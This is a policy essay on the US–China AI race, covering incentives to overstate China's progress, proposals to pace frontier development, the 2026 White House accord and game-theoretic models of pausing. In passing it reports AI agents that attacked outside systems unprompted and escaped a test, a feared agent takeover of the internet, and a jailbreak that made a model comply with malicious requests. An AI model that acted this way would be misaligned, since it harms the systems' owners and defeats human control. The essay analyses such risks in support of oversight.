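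### Who gains from overstating a rival?

Samm Sacks, a China scholar, said of Washington in an interview with Transformer, "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." In 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One of the officials later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests, would let China take the lead. The AI Now Institute found companies using the same argument in disputes over antitrust and privacy. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) says many governments have accepted this argument, and argues that security requires stronger rules.

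Overestimating a rival can bring armed services larger budgets. In June 1961 the US Air Force, which operated America's land-based missiles, gave the highest estimate of the Soviet missile force. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, correctly thought the Soviet Union had only a few missiles. Overestimates can also win votes for political leaders, as they did for Kennedy. Officials usually face more blame for underestimating a threat than for overestimating it, and that alone would push estimates upwards even if everyone were honest.

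Other groups benefit from different mistaken beliefs. Chinese state media like to report that China has almost caught up, much as Khrushchev liked to boast about missiles. Mozilla promotes open models, and its chief technology officer described its report as partly advocacy. People who want to slow AI down have a motive to doubt that there is a race. Transformer disclosed that its main funder has close links with Anthropic and has paid for work on catastrophic risks. According to Mint, analysts at PitchBook, a financial data company, suspect that AI companies' calls for safety are also a market strategy.

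A company that profits from fear of China could still be right about the threat, and the physicists who warned of a German bomb were wrong even though they had nothing to sell. It is more useful to check whether an estimate of the threat changes with the evidence or grows whenever a legislature debates a new rule. Someone who believes that China is months from a decisive weapon should also support measures that would hurt their own business, such as limits on chip sales. Amodei has called for such limits, and Nvidia, which sells the chips, has opposed them. Both positions are consistent with what each says about China, but the limits would also hurt Chinese developers that compete with Amodei's company.

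In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would have to be before it could slow down. Nobody had a clear answer. She found that many of them treated China's goals as if it had already met them, and assumed that having resources meant being able to use them, a mistake close to the one American analysts made about Soviet missile factories. For example, people often cite China's huge electricity supply, but it cannot replace the advanced chips that Chinese developers lack.

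Governments could guard against mistaken beliefs by asking several agencies with different interests to record what they expect Chinese developers to release over the next year, and what would change their minds. They could then compare the forecasts with the results and give more weight to the most accurate agencies. These forecasts would test whether China is racing and how close it is. They would help less in judging whether a lead would last, because nobody has yet had a lead large enough to find out.

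## What could relieve the pressure?

Many people in Washington want a bigger lead over China before they would consider slowing down, though those Qian spoke to couldn't say how big. Others propose agreeing with rivals on a slower pace, offering them something in return for restraint, or watching them so closely that nobody gains much by speeding up in secret. All of these depend on being able to check what developers are doing.

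### Building a lead and spending it on safety

A developer that is far ahead can stop to test its work and still finish first. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity (s = Δ/e), so doubling the lead doubles the leader's safety until it takes every precaution. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) applies similar reasoning to countries. Anthropic argues that if Chinese developers are close behind, American ones will feel more pressure to release models without prudent testing, and governments may be reluctant to regulate them. It wants the United States to tighten its chip export controls, stop Chinese companies from distilling American models, and spread the use of AI in democracies. It thinks a lead of 12 to 24 months may be possible, compared with the three to nine months that current measurements suggest.

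The American advantage in chips could support a longer lead. Anthropic cites an analysis that puts the computing power of Huawei's chips at 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Anthropic also argues that Chinese models have weaker safeguards. When American government testers used a common trick to get around the safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. These results are a good reason to worry about Chinese models, but not evidence that American companies would use a longer lead to be more careful.

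American companies also compete with each other. If Chinese developers fell 18 months behind, Anthropic and OpenAI would still be close rivals, and neither could safely use the 18 months to slow down unless the other did too. Three months before it published *2028*, Anthropic had dropped its own promise to pause. Governments don't always use a lead to slow down either. The Manhattan Project's scientists worked hardest after Germany had surrendered. In September 2026 President Trump told reporters that the United States was at least a year ahead of China and was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

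Slowing down also reduces the lead. Suppose the United States is 12 months ahead and works at half speed for a year. It makes six months' worth of progress while China makes 12, so the American lead shrinks to six months. The loss is smaller if China's progress depends on America's. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that a domestic slowdown would slow China too, because American companies would have less capable models for Chinese companies to draw on. If that reduced China's progress from 12 months to nine, the United States would still be nine months ahead.

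The more serious objection is that a laggard reacts to being held back. Suppose export controls increase the leader's lead from 0.2 to 0.3, but also raise enmity between the two sides from 0.5 to 0.8. By the formula above, the leader's safety then falls slightly, from 0.4 to 0.375. Nobody knows the real numbers, but a policy that widens the lead can reduce safety if it also raises enmity enough. The danger is greater if the laggard wants AI to offset a weakness elsewhere. Export controls leave that weakness in place and make AI harder to get, so the laggard has more reason to use whatever AI it has before that AI is safe.

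A government that relied on this remedy would have to verify how long the lead is and whether companies are using it for safety. It can't do either well today. Estimates of the lead differ by months and mostly leave out models that companies keep for internal use. An evaluator inside a company could record how much staff time and computing power go into safety, but somebody would first have to decide how much is enough. Anthropic currently promises to delay if it is leading and the risk is significant, but the promise includes no such amount.

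### Agreeing to slow down

Four months after *2028*, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a different remedy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly. He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face's systems without anyone asking them to. He feared that a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months, and thought an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

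Amodei's plan has three steps. Each company would give a team of outside evaluators permanent access, similar to an employee's, so that they could check whether it keeps its safety promises. Companies in democracies would agree on common safety standards and on limits on the speed of unchecked progress. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. He does not want to halt training, and he says the steps need not happen strictly in order. But the speed limits depend on the evaluators, because a company has little reason to slow down if it can't tell whether its rivals have.

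Other American AI leaders supported Anthropic's Dario Amodei in general terms. "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," wrote OpenAI's Sam Altman, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Altman also promised to let in outside evaluators. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" but didn't back any specific policy, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. At about the same time, Mark Zuckerberg argued that the market already makes companies careful, which would reduce the need for an agreement.

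The two governments were much less receptive. According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump rejected a slowdown, and the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the plan an attempt to curb China's AI development and exclude it from global governance. The Chinese suspicion has some basis. Amodei wants any slowdown to keep China from overtaking the United States and its allies, and he supports tighter restrictions on chips and distillation. This resembles asking side B in the constructed game to give up the technology and stay weaker, with no concession in return. China might still accept if it feared a disaster enough, but the plan gives it no other reason to.

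Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself, and notes that Amodei wants to slow a race that his company is winning. A limit on everyone's speed could help the leading company keep its lead. That is a good reason for outsiders to set the limit, but it doesn't show that a slower pace would be less safe. Competitors who agree to hold back products may also break antitrust law, and Amodei accepts that some kinds of coordination would need government support.

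*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. Amodei still thinks Anthropic can improve the whole industry by competing at the front. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices made them choose it, and says those companies then become more interested in the practice. But he admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's example leads others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices. Amodei also concedes that a company in second place can spread good practices, so there is a stronger case for being careful than for being first.

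Evaluators could verify a slowdown inside American companies fairly soon. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and a team with access to a company's computers could see which models it is training and how much computing power it is using. Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Access alone doesn't ensure that problems get fixed, however. The US Federal Reserve had found serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank before it collapsed in 2023, but did not make the bank fix them quickly enough.

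Verification between countries is much further off. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose an agreement led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and forbid dangerous research. Verification is central to their proposal because the two governments don't trust each other. Limits on training are probably easier to check than limits on research, since a large training run needs a large data centre, while a few people can work out a better method on a whiteboard. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the United States use its talks with China to prepare ways of verifying an agreement, and that countries with national AI institutes develop the technical means together. These are sensible first steps, but they imply that the tools are not ready.

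### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's new term for AI. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of control:

- Each company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure they don't hack into systems.
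- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them as well.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

None of these layers limits speed, so two companies could pass every audit while doubling the rate at which they improve their models. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." In Gan's scenario, extra safety research did much less good when labs kept racing.

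The accord is also voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos attended the meeting but did not sign. The accord names no common auditor or testing method, so a company could choose a lenient auditor. The outside audits could still be useful if Congress or the companies later agreed on a speed limit, because auditors who already knew the companies' systems could start checking compliance much sooner. Zuckerberg called the accord a starting point for industry-wide standards, and the signatories allowed that its measures might become law.

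### What Trump and Xi agreed

Xi Jinping finished a state visit to Washington four days before the White House accord. According to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue about AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two militaries also planned a memorandum on crisis communication.

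The incident channel could keep either country from mistaking an accident for an attack. Suppose an American company's agent escaped from a test, as OpenAI's agents did in July, and broke into a Chinese power company. Chinese officials might suspect the US government, but a quick call explaining what happened, with technical details they could check, might stop them from retaliating. The channel would help less if one side had reason to think the other was using it to disguise a real attack. It also does nothing to slow AI development in either country.

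Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterwards he said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Xi's reported remarks were more general. He called for coordination against AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

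The agreement on military operations would be very hard to verify. An inspector examining a drone could not tell whether a person would approve its next attack, and an army could change the software within minutes. The agreement's reach also depends on what counts as a "major" operation. A single drone strike probably doesn't, so the pressure towards autonomy that jamming has created in Ukraine could continue.

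Both governments are keeping these talks separate from the race. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected. Bessent said the understanding on human control had "nothing to do with competition". This separation may have made the understanding easier to reach, but it means neither side used the understanding to bargain over chips or speed.

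### Trading one technology for another

In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) study such a bargain. In their model, two states do research that brings benefits along the way and a large prize for whoever first develops transformative AI. Some discoveries turn out to harm both sides. The laggard can agree not to pursue the most dangerous kind of technology, and the leader shares some of its other discoveries in return. The states then duplicate less research, and because the leader has already tested what it shares, the laggard can avoid repeating its mistakes.

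Stafford and Trager explain why the leader often can't simply pay the laggard to stay out of the race. Suppose the laggard is one year behind and the leader offers it money every year. After five years without research, the laggard is six years behind and can no longer threaten to race, so the leader stops paying. The laggard foresees this and refuses at the start. A single large payment fails because the laggard can take the money and race anyway. If the leader shares knowledge instead, the laggard stays close enough to re-enter the race, so the leader has a continuing reason to keep its side of the bargain.

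Whether such a bargain can work depends on the gap between the two states and on what they gain from research. If ordinary advances in AI bring only small benefits, the leader can persuade a laggard that is far enough behind to stay out. If those benefits are larger and being first to transformative AI is very valuable, the laggard must be close enough to force the leader to make a deal. When the stakes are high, a bargain sometimes works only if the gap is neither too large nor too small, presumably because a laggard that has almost caught up would rather try to win. This complicates Anthropic's hope of negotiating from a large lead, because a leader two years ahead may have a strong position in the talks but little reason to concede anything.

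Stafford and Trager's main historical case is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries promise not to build nuclear weapons and receive help with civilian nuclear power. About 40 countries could develop nuclear weapons, but only nine have. The treaty isn't the only reason, since many of the others rely on an ally's nuclear weapons for protection. Civilian help can also spread the technology the treaty is meant to contain. India, which never joined the treaty, made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

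A rival that wants a technology as an offset is harder to satisfy. Suppose side B has a small navy and wants autonomous submarines to keep side A's larger navy away from its coast. B would welcome help with medical AI, but would be just as exposed. A would have to offer something that makes up for B's small navy, such as sensors that give early warning of an approaching fleet, or a promise to keep its ships further away. As in the constructed game, B must gain more from the offer than from a race, and A must lose less by making the offer than by racing. Early-warning sensors are promising because they help B defend itself without helping it attack. A loses little by sharing them if it only wants to avoid being attacked, but a good deal if it uses its navy to put pressure on B.

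This form of the bargain makes no sense if the offsetting side is ahead in the technology. The United States could not have shared its sensors and precision weapons with the Soviet Union in the 1970s without giving up the advantage that made up for its smaller army. Instead, the Soviet Union would have had to shrink its army. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe did something similar by setting equal limits on tanks for NATO and the Warsaw Pact, which required much larger cuts from the Warsaw Pact.

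For AI today, the United States could offer China chips, or methods for making models safer, in return for limits on the most dangerous military or self-improving systems. It would give up less by sharing safety methods, but in Stafford and colleagues' earlier model, a partial improvement in safety can lead both sides to take more risks. Trump has ruled out broader sharing for now. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said after the September summit, according to CBS News.

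Under such a bargain, the leader would need to check that the laggard was not working on the forbidden technology, and the laggard would need to check that the leader was sharing what it had promised. Stafford and Trager find that the bargain can survive imperfect monitoring. They suggest that the leader could hand over all its research up to a certain date, or disclose particular milestones on a schedule. They also think a leader would have trouble hiding a discovery while selling products based on it. That last point is less reassuring for AI, since companies now use their best models internally before selling them.

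It would also be hard to define which technology is permitted. A country with a civilian reactor still needs highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium for a bomb, and inspectors know how to look for both. But an AI model that plans a hospital's deliveries can plan an army's with few changes. A narrow ban, such as one on training runs above a certain size, would be easier to verify than a ban on military uses, though no international body today has inspectors who could check either.

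### Watching a rival and responding

A developer can hold back without trusting its rival if it would soon notice the rival speeding up and could still catch up. Fudenberg and Koh work out when this is enough to keep two profit-seeking firms from racing. Each firm chooses its speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety research advances steadily at a speed g, which lies between 0 and 1. Once the more advanced firm's capability exceeds what safety research can handle, there is a constant danger of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. Both firms do better by keeping pace with safety research than by racing together if

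λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

Here λ is the effective hazard, a single rate that summarises the danger of racing from the point where capability and safety are level. A firm's own progress raises its profits at the rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at the rate β, so both firms' profits grow at the rate α − β when both go at full speed. The right side of the formula is the growth the firms give up by going only as fast as safety research. For example, if racing makes profits grow by 10 percent a year and safety research moves at half of full speed, pacing is better when the hazard is at least 5 percent a year. If safety research moves at 80 percent of full speed, a hazard of 2 percent is enough. Faster safety research therefore reduces the profit growth that firms give up by pacing, and it also makes the technology safer.

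Meeting this condition does not guarantee restraint. Fudenberg and Koh find that, of racing and lasting restraint, only racing is an equilibrium at low hazards and only restraint is at high hazards. In between, either can last, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. Public promises like Altman's could help in this middle range even if nobody can enforce them. The firms in the model care only about their own profits, so firms that also cared about the harm to everyone else would hold back more readily.

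The leader's part in this arrangement would be politically difficult. It advances to a chosen distance beyond safety research and then pauses, while the laggard continues at full speed until it catches up. A government that sees its lead in AI as protection for its other advantages would find it hard to give up that lead. Delay could also make a pause less likely. In the model, two level firms pause if they are slightly beyond what is safe, but keep racing if they have gone too far past it, so an industry that waits for better evidence of danger may wait until firms no longer have an incentive to pause.

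Secrecy makes the pressure harder to relieve. Suppose two firms have agreed to pause and one secretly resumes at full speed. If its new models stay hidden for six months, it gains six months on its rival. Such delays happen, as with Anthropic's unreleased models. Another 2026 paper examines the speed of monitoring in a race where a firm that stops can't start again. Early information is especially valuable in such a race, because a firm that finds it has stopped alone can't rejoin.

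Embedded evaluators could shorten the delay. A company that fears copying won't let them tell its rivals everything, but they could still confirm that it had stayed within an agreed limit on computing power or training without describing its methods. This is possible now at companies that give evaluators enough access. Countries can use satellites to see a rival's data centres and their power lines, but not to tell whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

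Fudenberg and Koh mention harsher proposals, in which the United States and China keep each other from racing by threatening to sabotage or destroy each other's data centres. A country can make such a threat without trusting its rival, but it must know what the rival is building, and a false alarm could start a war.

Roussel and colleagues ask when a state would pause out of self-interest alone. In their model of pausing or racing, a state compares the cost of a catastrophe, C, with the value of winning safely, which counts as 1. If its rival is pausing, it should pause as well when

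C ≥ W(1 − e^(−B))P / (1 − s) − 1.

W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. P is the rival's chance of winning if both sides make the same choice, s is the chance that a racing winner avoids catastrophe (0.85), and B measures how much racing improves a state's odds. With W at its maximum and fairly little uncertainty about the technology (which makes B equal to 1.5), their formulas give these thresholds:

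| Smallest cost of catastrophe at which a state pauses | Equal rivals | Leader with a 90% chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader, if the laggard pauses** | 1.6 | 0 |
| **Laggard, if the leader pauses** | 1.6 | 3.7 |
| **Leader, even if the laggard races** | 8.9 | 1.0 |
| **Laggard, even if the leader races** | 8.9 | 16.8 |

A large lead makes the leader much more willing to pause and the laggard much less willing. If both states think a catastrophe would be twice as bad as winning would be good, a strong leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome subversion. This is another reason to doubt that a long American lead would make China easier to persuade.

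A concession could help by reducing what the laggard stands to gain. If the laggard's W were 0.5 instead of 1, it would join a pause at a cost of 1.3 instead of 3.7. When a country wants AI to offset a weaker army, its W is high partly because of that weakness, so an agreement on conventional forces could make an AI pause easier to sustain.

Roussel and colleagues accept that a moratorium currently seems hard to achieve. They expect it to become easier as governments take the danger more seriously, and cite the safety summits and institutes that followed the expert warnings of 2023. But governments can worry about AI and still think that losing the race would be worse, as Trump's remarks after the September summit suggest. The model also lets each state choose only once, so it can't show whether a pause would last for several years.

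Verification matters most for equal rivals that put the harm from a catastrophe between the thresholds of 1.6 and 8.9, because each will pause if it can see that the other has. A state that would pause even if its rival raced has no need to inspect anything, and an inspection won't change the mind of one that would race even if its rival paused.
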